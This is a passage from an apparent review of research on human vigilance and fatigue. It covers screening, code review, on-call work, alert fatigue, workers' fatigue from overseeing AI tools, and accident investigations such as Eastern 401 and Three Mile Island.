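The field results therefore conflict less with the laboratory results than the headline finding suggests. The best-supported laboratory finding was that people become more reluctant to report, and mammogram readers do too. Whether this counts as a decline depends partly on the definition. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, defined the vigilance decrement as a decrease in sensitivity (in medicine, the hit rate) or an increase in specificity (the share of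 healthy women whom the reader correctly clears). The English readers had a decrement by that definition, although in 2024 the same rise in specificity counted as an improvement.

Which description is more useful depends on how much harm false alarms and missed cancers do. In Norway, over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women and cancer detections fell by 0.2 per 1,000, so readers made about 50 fewer unnecessary recalls for each additional cancer they missed.

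The result matters for rules about breaks. English guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes because people who search for too long are thought to miss more. But breast screening readers recalled more women after a break, and the most after a night away from the screen. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already reported higher recall in the first ten cases after a break among seven readers at one centre. Compulsory breaks would therefore send more healthy women for tests and might find a few more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues would let readers assess up to 200 women without a break if they wish, which is reasonable if one accepts possibly missing a few cancers to spare healthy women from tests.

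### Baggage screeners

European rules let airport staff inspect X-ray images of bags for 20 minutes at a time, after which they take a break or do another job. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues cite an airport security expert for the claim that this limit probably came from vigilance research rather than studies of baggage screening. They got permission to relax the limit for 18 weeks at an international airport.

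Twenty-two baggage screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 kept to the usual 20. Software projected pictures of weapons and other threats onto images of real bags, and the researchers counted how many the screeners caught. The two groups caught almost the same share, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the share caught held steady when bags came at a low or average rate and fell over time when they came at a high rate. Only about 15% of images came at the high rate.

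Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern in records from another airport. Screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower paces, the detection rate didn't fall.

A much larger set of records shows a decline even within the legal limit. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed 642,035 planted threats shown to 1,482 screeners. Sessions nearly always lasted about 20 minutes. The hit rate fell with time on task, and fell faster at a high workload, but the effect was tiny. One standard deviation of extra time would lower a hit rate of 85% by about a third of a percentage point. The hit rate was more than a full percentage point higher in a quiet room away from the passengers. The screeners weren't assigned to rooms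 at random, so something else may account for part of that difference.

Neither study could distinguish a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity, because the airports' systems did not record false-alarm rates. However, Buser and colleagues found that screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, which resembles the pattern in mammography. The rarity of targets has a similar effect. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that changing how often threats appeared in a simulated 60-minute task shifted the criterion.

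The planted threats make screening easier to do well. In the 2023 study, about one image in 45 contained a planted threat, so screeners saw far more apparent weapons than passengers really carry, and the software told them immediately whether they had caught each one. Frequent targets and feedback both help observers in laboratory studies. The data therefore show how well people keep detecting threats with this help, and a team without it shouldn't expect to do as well.

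### Radar operators and air traffic controllers

The 1944 Royal Air Force report that preceded Mackworth's experiments described a drop in detection after 30 minutes among operators searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. It gave few details of its method and omitted the number of operators. In 1995, Pigeau and colleagues mixed simulated aircraft into the live displays of 16 operators at NORAD, the North American air defence command, and found no decline in performance. With so few operators, the study could have missed a modest one.

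None of the four real-work studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found used air traffic controllers' errors, so the NORAD experiment is the closest evidence. It isn't very close, because surveillance operators look for aircraft, while controllers keep known aircraft apart, talk to pilots and plan ahead.

Error records could help, but counts of errors by time on position are easy to misread. Suppose half of all turns at a position last 30 minutes, half last an hour, and the risk of an error never changes. Two-thirds of the errors will fall in the first half-hour because controllers spend twice as much total time in the first half-hour as in the second. An analyst has to divide the errors in each period by the time worked in it and allow for traffic. If supervisors relieve people during quiet spells, long turns will also differ from short ones in ways other than length.

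### Where declines within 5 to 15 minutes come from

*Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026), a recent paper from the University of Chichester, gives a much bleaker account of real work, in which performance deteriorates within 5 to 15 minutes across military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings. The claim comes from *The dangers of occupational vigilance* (Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer, 2026), which reviews 12 studies and states in its summary that the evidence "relies heavily on laboratory simulations". The five-minute figure for lifeguards comes from a comparison of experts and novices on a lifeguarding task. These studies usefully bring occupational subject matter into experiments, but they mostly can't show how often people miss things on the job.

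Sharpe, Horne and Blacker also misread the size of the effect. They conclude that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance, based on the review's values above 0.7 for partial eta squared, a measure of effect size. Partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes, such as lasting differences between people, so it can be high even when time on task explains only a small share of the total variation. In the 2023 airport study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

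Sharpe, Horne and Blacker also give examples of fatigue from lost sleep, including radiologists after night shifts and sailors who slept badly. They acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes compensate, and they present a fixed biological limit as possible but unproven.

*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026), a University of Washington dissertation, has a similar limitation. In the healthcare part, participants took a reaction-time test and read electrocardiograms as an experimental task, and their sleep and surroundings helped predict their vigilance. In the driving part, people in a simulator attended a virtual meeting while the car drove itself, then had to take over. They responded faster to an emergency-style warning than to a calmer one. This is relevant to alarm design, but a single takeover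 can't show a decline in vigilance over time, and neither part used records of errors at work.

### Why detection holds up better at work

Control over the pace is the best-supported explanation. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader finishes with it, and in laboratory studies, too, performance declined little or not at all when signals stayed available until people responded. The airport results fit this explanation, because screeners had at most 20 seconds per image and their hit rate fell when bags came quickly. An engineer who can pause a queue of changes is better placed than one who watches live traffic.

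Mammogram readers also choose when to stop. Someone who notices their attention slipping can get up, so the long sessions in the data come from people who felt able to continue. Comparing sessions of equal length doesn't remove this problem, because nobody made tired readers stay. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study could also leave early. They averaged 35 minutes of the 60 allowed, and those who answered a questionnaire said that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes. The study's results support longer limits for people who may stop, but provide little evidence about people who have to continue.

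Experience and selection probably help. In England, people who read mammograms must examine those of at least 5,000 women a year, take an annual test and compare their results with those of their peers. People who do badly at such work, or can't bear it, may leave before researchers can study them. Buser and colleagues analysed only screeners who had completed at least eight sessions. But experience isn't always enough, since experienced lifeguards' performance still declined in the experiments that Sharpe and colleagues cite.

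The stakes may matter too. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the conditions of vigilance experiments create the decrement, and radiologists are known to perform differently in experiments and in the clinic. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues re-analysed six laboratory studies, in each of which 8 to 22 people read 27 to 100 images. The task was close to clinical work, but no patient's health depended on it. Researchers have seen decrements in such settings. High stakes could reduce the decrement by motivating readers or by making them lenient from the outset. A reader who reports even faint signs can become somewhat stricter and still report the clear ones. About four in five of the women recalled in the English trial turned out not to have cancer, which is consistent with lenient reading.

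The effect of richer material is harder to assess. Every mammogram is different, and an expert can sometimes sense that something is abnormal within a quarter of a second, so a shorter search does less harm to accuracy. The work may also be less boring than watching a clock. But rich tasks also tend to be self-paced and done by trained people, so field records can't isolate the effect of the material. An experiment could isolate it by giving the same readers the same images at a fixed pace and at a free pace.

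Faults that nobody finds needn't distort the trend in detection. If cancers are spread evenly through a session, a 5% fall in the number detected means a 5% fall in the hit rate, whatever the total. The overall miss rate is harder to measure. The Norwegian study did not include missed cancers. The English researchers looked for them, but some of the 2,046 later cancers must have grown after the screening, and some that the readers missed may never have been recorded. Detection could stay steady throughout a session even if every reader always overlooked a certain kind of fault.

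Airports can count misses because they know which threats they planted, but the count applies only to threats that resemble the planted ones. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study caught about 85% of the projected images. In an undercover operation that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention, airport staff missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The airports, objects and hiding methods differed, so the figures don't measure the same ability, but a high detection rate for projected images doesn't guarantee a high rate for hidden objects.

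## Fatigue and alert load among engineers and operators

Unlike a mammogram reader, who can take a break when their attention slips and come back later, an engineer on call has to respond when the fault occurs, which may be at three in the morning after a bad week.

People tend to group sleepiness with two other conditions, alert fatigue and burnout. Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many that were false or unimportant, and a well-rested person can have it. Burnout is a lasting reaction to stress at work, which psychologists usually measure as exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of doing the job well. A rota that allows more rest may help a sleepy engineer, but it won't make an alarm that is often false more believable.

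### Programming after a night without sleep

In *Need for Sleep* (2018), Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues tested 45 final-year computer science students at an Italian university. Twenty-three agreed to stay awake the night before, and 22 slept as usual. At nine in the morning, they all had 90 minutes to write a program that turns English into Pig Latin, a word game in which "hello" becomes "ellohay". The researchers then ran each program against 13 hidden checks.

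The rested students' programs passed an average of 29% of the checks (about four), compared with 14% (about two) for the sleepless students' programs. The 14% excludes eight students who claimed to have stayed awake but did as well as usual, or better, on some part of a reaction-time test. Including them raises the average to 15%. The sleepless students also did less work in the programming software and were less likely to write a test before the code it checked, but these differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three hypotheses.

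Italian law and university rules prevented the researchers from making anyone go without sleep, so the students chose their own groups. The two groups had similar grades and experience, which makes a large difference in ability unlikely. However, some students in the "sleepless" group reported being awake for only 16 hours, a normal day for most people, while the rested group averaged just 6.5 hours of sleep. Six of the sleepless students recorded no recognisable development activity, compared with one of the rested students. Part of the drop in quality may therefore come from students who barely started, rather than from students who wrote worse code.

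The experiment measured how well novices write code and did not test how well anyone finds faults in it. Medical research that Fucci and colleagues cite shows that people do worse on attention tasks the longer they go without sleep, so a sleepy reviewer would probably do worse too. But the halving applies to beginners on one small exercise and doesn't show that a tired senior engineer misses twice as many faults.

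### How much code a reviewer can check

In code review, another programmer reads a change before it becomes part of the shared program. Reviewers can usually take their time, but they still have to fit a large change around their other work.

The best-known advice about the size of code reviews comes from a ten-month study of 50 developers at Cisco. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code, according to an account in CM Crossroads by Smart Bear, the software company that ran it. The developers used Smart Bear's own review product, so the company had an interest in showing that such reviews work. Duerschmid's *Modern Code Review* cites the study for the common rules that a reviewer's effectiveness drops sharply beyond 200 to 400 lines and that no session should last more than 60 to 90 minutes.

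The data are weaker than the rules suggest. In a blog summary, Conley explains that the defect records in the product's database were unreliable, so the researchers randomly sampled 300 of the reviews and counted defects from the discussions. They defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, and measured success by the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. That number can fall in large reviews because reviewers get tired or careless, but also because large changes often contain a lot of simple code with little to correct. Nobody had counted all the defects in the code, so the figures can't show what proportion of them reviewers found.

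Duerschmid also reports a 2025 study of 212,687 proposed changes in 82 open-source projects, in which 66% to 75% of detected defects were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. This is weak evidence of how well people review changes of that size, because if most code arrives in such changes, most detected defects will be there too, even if reviewers are equally good at every size.

Reading speed has a clearer relationship with detection. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises several older studies of formal code inspections, including a 1991 study by Russell. The last two columns below are derived from the detection rates it reports for Russell's study.

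| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour | Errors found in 1,500 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 56 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 23 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 12 |

Inspectors found about six errors an hour at any speed, so the fast inspectors found less than a quarter as many errors as the slow ones in the same amount of code. Counting errors per hour would hide this difference. Inspectors may have read faster where the code was cleaner, which would exaggerate the effect, but two other studies in the summary had similar results. A team that has to inspect 1,500 lines by the end of the day should expect to miss more errors than one that has until next week.

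None of this is necessarily fatigue, since a rested person in a hurry also misses things. A better test of time on task is whether reviewers miss more in the files they read last. Fregnan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by having 106 participants review a change with two defects planted in different files. Swapping the files made no difference to how often participants found one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. That defect may have taken more effort to see, or participants may have stopped looking once they had found something. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examines the same question and notes that review is demanding enough for attention to decline towards the end of a set of changes. A team could have a second reviewer start with the last file, as the English breast-screening trial had its second readers work in reverse order.

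Records from real projects suggest that the breadth of a code change matters as well as its length. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The best predictor of a miss was the number of directories the change touched, with more directories making a miss more likely. Reviewers caught more defects when the review took longer and when they had reviewed the same file before. Those who had done more reviews overall tended to catch fewer, possibly because the busiest reviewers have the least time for each change, but the study can't confirm this explanation.

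*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) lists limits that some projects set on the size of a code change. Google considers 100 lines usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, and the Linux kernel accepts no more than 100 lines in a fix to a stable release. The paper also cites two studies that found review more effective on smaller changes. The exact limits are matters of judgement, but the advice to keep changes small is sound.

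A small change doesn't guarantee a good review, either. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. *Does Order Matter?* cites a study in which 75% of the defects reviewers found concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, so people who judge review by the number of comments may overestimate how many dangerous faults it stops.

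### Nights on call

In software teams that run a service around the clock, engineers usually take turns being on call, often for a week at a time. Monitoring software sends an alert to the engineer's phone when a measurement such as the error rate crosses a set limit. If the engineer doesn't acknowledge the alert within a few minutes, the software calls someone else. The work involves less vigilance than radar watching because the engineer doesn't have to watch anything between alerts. But the engineer has to stay near a computer, sober and ready to be woken.

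Even a modest loss of sleep has measurable effects. Fucci and colleagues describe a study of more than 31,000 Microsoft users that compared sleep records from wearable devices with typing and clicking speed in a search engine. After a single night of less than six hours, people were up to 4% slower. After two such nights in a row, they took up to six days to recover fully. An engineer who sleeps badly for the first two nights of an on-call week may therefore still be a little slow at the end of it. A 4% delay in typing hardly matters, though, and the study doesn't show how much worse these people were at diagnosing a fault.

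Waiting for a call can disturb sleep even if none comes. In 1988 Torsvall and Åkerstedt recorded the sleep of ships' engineers on nights when an engine-room alarm might wake them and on nights when it couldn't. When the engineers were on call, their sleep was shorter and lighter, their hearts beat faster, and they felt sleepier the next day. Some of the disturbance appeared before any alarm had sounded, and the researchers attributed it to apprehension. The study was small, but it is among the few pieces of evidence that working engineers stay physically alert when nothing is happening. It measured sleep and arousal rather than hypervigilance, and it didn't show that the heightened arousal lasts beyond the nights on call.

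If anticipation matters, the number of calls is a poor measure of the strain. Suppose a service calls its engineer at random, on average once every two nights. In a week, calls will interrupt about three nights and leave about four quiet. A team that counts only the calls will conclude that the engineer slept well on four nights, although the engineer went to bed on all seven expecting the phone to ring.

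The most widely quoted limit, from Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, is two incidents per 12-hour shift for the engineers who keep Google's services running. The limit is based on workload. An incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing a review afterwards, so two fill a shift. Alerts with the same cause count as one incident.

This limit is sensible for workload, but it doesn't protect sleep. Incidents at one and four in the morning comply with it and still disrupt sleep, as does one incident that sends ten alerts between midnight and dawn. The book addresses sleep separately, recommending that teams on different continents hand the service over so that nobody covers the night. A small company with one office can't do that, and would do better to count the nights when anyone was woken and give those people the next morning off.

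The book also warns against too few incidents, since engineers who are rarely on call lose touch with the system, which is the same problem Bainbridge described. A team that limits incidents therefore needs to replace the lost practice, for example by rehearsing failures during the day.

### Errors by hour and length of shift

Operators of power plants, factories and control rooms more often work fixed shifts, and researchers have studied their accidents for decades. In 2003 Folkard and Tucker pooled published figures on injuries and accidents from several industries. The risk was about 18% higher on afternoon shifts than on morning shifts, and about 30% higher on night shifts. Over successive night shifts, it was about 6% higher on the second night than on the first, 17% higher on the third and 36% higher on the fourth.

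Shift length mattered at least as much. Risk rose steeply after the eighth or ninth hour, and by the twelfth it was about double the average for the first eight. A plant that replaces three 8-hour shifts with two 12-hour ones gives its staff more days off, which may let them recover better, but it also adds the hours when accidents are most frequent.

Risk within a night shift didn't follow the body clock closely. People are usually sleepiest shortly before dawn, but the accident rate was highest in the first few hours of the shift and then fell, apart from a small rise between 3 and 4 a.m. One explanation is that people do less work later in the night, so they spend less time using machines that could injure them. Differences in exposure also affect the error counts of air traffic controllers.

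These figures are for accidents, many of which are unrelated to missed signals. They support shorter shifts and fewer nights in a row, but nobody can convert a 30% higher risk of injury into a miss rate for a control-room operator.

Programmers leave a more direct record, because version-control software stores the time of every change. In 2011, Eyolfson, Tan and Lam used these records to trace bugs in the Linux kernel and the PostgreSQL database to the changes that introduced them. Changes made between midnight and 4 a.m. were more likely to contain a bug, and those made between 7 a.m. and noon were the least likely. Sleepiness could explain this pattern, but so could long workdays, deadlines or stubborn problems, and the records can't separate these causes. They also don't show whether a reviewer would have caught the bugs.

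### Alerts that are nearly all false

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's computers for intruders. Their analysts work through queues of alerts from detection software, and most of the alerts turn out not to involve an intruder.

This is partly because attacks are rare, just as most of the inspector's reports were false because faults were rare. If an intruder causes ten of a million daily events, software that flags all ten and one in every thousand harmless events will produce alerts that are 99% false.

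For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that they received far too many false alerts. But many of the alerts they called false correctly described what had happened. For example, an alert might report a network scan that turned out to be an administrator's routine work. The researchers call these alerts benign triggers. More accurate detection wouldn't remove them, because the software has already detected the event accurately. It has no information about the context, such as the fact that this administrator scans the network every Tuesday.

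Vectra AI reported in 2023 that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. The company sells detection software, so it benefits if existing tools look bad. If the other 17% were all real attacks, the average team would face about 760 every day. That is hard to believe, so the "true" alerts in the survey must include many harmless events. The 83% therefore reflects analysts' annoyance more than the software's error rate.

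Analysts cope by learning which kinds of alert they can safely ignore. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite Alahmadi and colleagues and later work as evidence of this, and regard it as rational. The arithmetic supports that view. If one kind of alert arrives 200 times a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. If only one in 20,000 is an intrusion, the team would spend about 1,700 hours checking alerts for each intrusion it found.

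Ignoring a whole class of alerts is more dangerous than becoming a little stricter about each one, because an analyst who closes the class unread misses every intrusion in it, including the blatant ones that a stricter analyst would still notice. More sleep or appeals to be careful won't change this, because the analyst's experience of the alerts stays the same. Someone has to repair the rule that produces the alerts, or at least suppress it openly so that the team knows what it has stopped watching.

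Interviews can show that analysts ignore alerts, but not how much this delays the response to a real one. Hospital studies provide some evidence of such delays. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and others in which staff responded measurably more slowly to true events after many false ones. A nurse who hears up to 350 alarms per bed per day has a different job from a security analyst, but both have to pick out real events among many false alarms.

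Conklin and colleagues consider a harder case, the technician on a submarine who runs the combat systems and also watches a security display for nearly 1,000 connected devices. Evidence of an intruder may appear in the same list as a notice about outdated printer software. The crew can't fix some of the faults at sea, and other alerts come from the way the system was installed and will never clear. The technician is busiest near the surface, in crowded waters and during frequent manoeuvres, which is also when an intrusion would do the most harm.

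Their proposed system would estimate the technician's workload from data that the submarine already collects, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, and hold back low-value alerts when the workload is high. It would hold back fewer alerts when the submarine is connected to outside networks and more exposed to attack. The researchers acknowledge that a person who sees only what the software selects may start to approve everything, so they would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and make the technician review a sample. The system is still a design, and the researchers say they have not yet tested whether the submarine's data predict how well people review alerts.

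### The survey on "AI brain fry"

People who use several AI tools at work may have a new version of the same problem, with a stream of output to check instead of alerts. Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about it for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Harvard Business Review, 2026). BCG advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in finding that the tools exhaust people.

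According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the main question was whether people had ever become mentally fatigued from using or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could cope with. Among AI users, 14% said yes. According to ITPro, the share was 18% in software engineering and 16% in IT, compared with 26% in marketing. Since 14% of the whole sample would be only about 208 people, the figures for single occupations must be based on small numbers of people.

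Fortune (2026) reports that people whose work needed a lot of oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload. People using up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, but those using four or more reported a sharp drop in productivity.

iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026) says that workers who had experienced "brain fry" also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, meaning errors with consequences for safety, outcomes or important decisions. Nobody checked the workers' output, so these figures include only errors that people noticed and were willing to admit. They leave out faults that workers missed and never learned of, which is a serious gap in a survey about oversight.

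The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* states that the condition "generates" the 39% increase in major errors. A survey that questions people only once can't show this. Overload may lead employees both to use more AI and to make more mistakes. People who have made a serious mistake may afterwards check AI output more closely and find the checking tiring. People who are unhappy with their jobs may report more fatigue and more errors. The main question also asks people to report a kind of fatigue "that results from" AI, so anyone who says yes is judging the cause of their fatigue, which people aren't very good at.

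The survey gives some reason to treat this fatigue as separate from burnout, as the researchers do. Despite its title, Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* reports that workers who used AI to cut down on routine tasks had lower burnout. The same tools may therefore relieve burnout, which is chronic, when they take over dull work, and cause acute fatigue when they create more things to check. Sleepiness is a third possibility, since a person with mental fog and a headache after a day of checking AI output might also have slept only five hours. It is unclear from the published summaries whether the researchers allowed for that.

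### Studies that follow people over time

Researchers who survey the same people more than once can at least see which changes came first. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed software engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 of them answered both times. Over those six months, their work shifted from creating code towards verifying it. Vella and Blincoe propose calling the work of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering work".

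In both surveys, 84% of all respondents said that AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered twice, the share who said it had worsened at least one aspect of their experience rose from 14% to 27%. This increase is weaker evidence of mental fatigue than it looks, because the aspects included speed of feedback and the ability to concentrate without interruption as well as mental effort. In the second survey, 76% of the dissatisfied group reported a problem with concentration. The average rating for mental effort fell from 3.74 to 3.60 on a five-point scale, where anything above 3 means that AI made the work easier, and the fall could be due to chance. There was also no comparison group without AI, so a general decline in morale could have produced the same results.

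Larger studies of burnout have found small effects or none. Savolainen, Osma and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison contributes to work exhaustion in the context of workplace AI*, surveyed Finnish workers three times over a year, starting with 2,109 people. Exhaustion was associated with a tendency to compare oneself with others, but not with frequent AI use. Among people with a strong tendency to compare themselves, an exploratory analysis linked frequent AI use with slightly more exhaustion. The workers who dropped out were somewhat more exhausted at the outset than the rest, so the study may have lost some of the workers most relevant to its question.

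*Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* (Wang and Li, 2026) surveyed 313 employees in China twice, a month apart. Those who used AI more in the first survey had slightly more burnout in the second, even after the researchers adjusted for initial burnout. AI use explained about 1% of the variation. The link was strongest for a reduced sense of being effective at work, and it was not statistically significant for exhaustion, the part of burnout that most resembles fatigue.

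Wang and Li also found, in their main analysis, that people with more burnout used AI more a month later, perhaps to save effort, although the link was no longer significant in a second analysis. In a single survey, a reverse effect like this would look like harm done by AI.

*Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (Fang, Han and Ma, 2026) reviews 43 studies up to March 2026 and also describes divergent effects. Only 20 of the studies measured burnout or one of its recognised components.

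The Finnish and Chinese studies measured how much people used AI, not how much of its output they had to check. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft emails twenty times a day uses AI heavily but has hardly any oversight to do. The results count against the idea that AI exhausts everyone who uses it, but they barely test BCG's narrower claim about oversight.

Records of actual work avoid the problem of self-report, but they can leave the reasons for people's behaviour unclear. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of detailed activity logs from 800 developers. Those who used AI both wrote and deleted substantially more code. They may have been catching the AI's mistakes, or undoing suggestions they had accepted carelessly. To tell these apart, and to find out whether tired people do more of one than the other, researchers would need to combine such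 logs with sleep records and a count of the faults that got through.

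## Accident investigations

After a crash, accident investigators may combine a log of what the machine did from moment to moment, a recording of the people who were watching it, and an account of how much those people could have slept. They do this for only one failure at a time, but few experiments provide as much detail about a single lapse. Investigators mostly study lapses that ended badly, which limits what anyone can conclude from their work.

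### A crew preoccupied with a light

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades to deal with the problem. The flight ended in the crash mentioned earlier, after which airlines began to assign one pilot to monitor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), reconstructed the events from the voice and data recorders.

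At 11:36 p.m. the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer removed the lens of the nose gear light and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into a bay below the flight deck to check the nose gear by eye, and a maintenance specialist who was riding in the cockpit later went down to help. At 11:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned the chime or corrected the altitude. The captain and first officer were discussing how the lens might have gone in the wrong way.

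About a minute later, an air traffic controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar display and asked how things were "comin' along out there". The crew replied that they wanted to come back, and began to turn. At 11:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the ground. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died, two of them more than a week later.

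The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes, and their preoccupation with the light. This agrees well with the simulator results of Casner and Schooler, whose pilots missed far more callouts when they were also doing something else. The chime was a weak signal because it lasted half a second and people were talking. The altimeters were visible for the full minute and a half between the chime and the crash, but they could only have helped if the crew had looked at them.

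Having four people in the cockpit helped surprisingly little because the same fault occupied all of them, and two had gone below to look at it. If each had independently missed the descent a quarter of the time, as often as Casner and Schooler's pilots missed a callout, all four would have missed it about once in 250 times.

The evidence doesn't establish that the crew were hypervigilant, although they concentrated on one danger while another grew. Survivors described the flight as routine until the impact, nobody knows how tense the pilots were, and the whole episode lasted eight minutes. Easterbrook's theory attributes narrowed attention to high arousal, but an absorbing repair can narrow a calm person's attention too. The case does show that giving one warning extra attention can leave less for everything else. Dismukes, in an article on NASA research into distraction, describes almost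 the reverse accident, in which the crew of a DC-9, preoccupied with an unstable approach, didn't notice that their landing gear was still up and landed without it.

Other accidents involved failures like those on Eastern 401. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 and identified 302 crew errors. It classified 70 of these as failures to monitor or challenge a colleague, and found at least one such failure in 31 of the accidents. Most of the unchallenged errors contributed heavily to the accidents. In one case, the captain failed to relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance to the airport, and nobody else in the cockpit corrected the error.

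In some of the accidents, investigators couldn't tell whether the second crew member had missed the error or had noticed it and kept quiet. This is again the problem of separating sensitivity from criterion, and after a fatal crash there may be no surviving crew to interview.

### Too many alarms at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a cooling-water pump stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the industry body NEI, it stayed open for more than two hours while water that cooled the fuel escaped. Control-room instruments indicated that the valve was closed and that too much water was entering the reactor.

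*Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how the operators focused on the high water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and turned off one of the pumps that were adding water. By its figures, about 700 gallons a minute were leaving through the stuck valve and another 100 through a drain line, while the one remaining pump added 50. The reactor was therefore losing about 750 gallons a minute while the operators worried that it had too much water.

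The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were in places where the operators couldn't see them. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, even in normal operation. Operators who always see that many lit alarms learn that a lit alarm usually needs no action, much as security analysts learn to close whole classes of alerts without reading them.

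More alertness would have helped only if it had led the operators to distrust the panel. For anyone relying on the valve indicator alone, d′ was zero, because the indicator gave the same reading whether the valve was closed or stuck open. But there was other evidence. About 15 minutes into the accident, rising pressure opened a relief valve on the tank that was catching the escaping water. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that the operators discounted many such signs. They had already decided what the problem was, as the crew over the Everglades had.

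The President's Commission held that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. In a passage that Physics Today quotes, it attributed this action to poor training, unclear procedures, the control room's design and organisations' failure to learn from earlier incidents. One such failure began more than a year before the accident, when an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another electricity producer, analysed how the water level in a pressurizer could rise while pressure fell. The commission found that his analysis had reached the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator, but that nobody had warned the companies that ran such plants.

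### Sleep at the controls

At Peach Bottom, another nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, investigators discovered operators' inattention before it had led to an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that the agency's regional office received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. On 31 March the NRC ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. Another NRC paper, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, adds that operators had played video games, read unrelated material and at times left the control room unattended.

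The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* that the sleeping had gone on during night shifts for at least five months and that supervisors had also been falling asleep. The NRC had learned of it from a tip. Laboratory observers did better when D. C. Fraser was in the room, but he was awake and interested in the result. Colleagues on a night shift share the same hours and dull displays, and may come to share the same habits, so their lapses are far from independent.

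The NRC blamed both the operators and their managers. It fined 33 current or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each and proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company. According to an NRC statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, all levels of plant management "either knew or should have known". The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also lists management's failure to identify and correct the problem.

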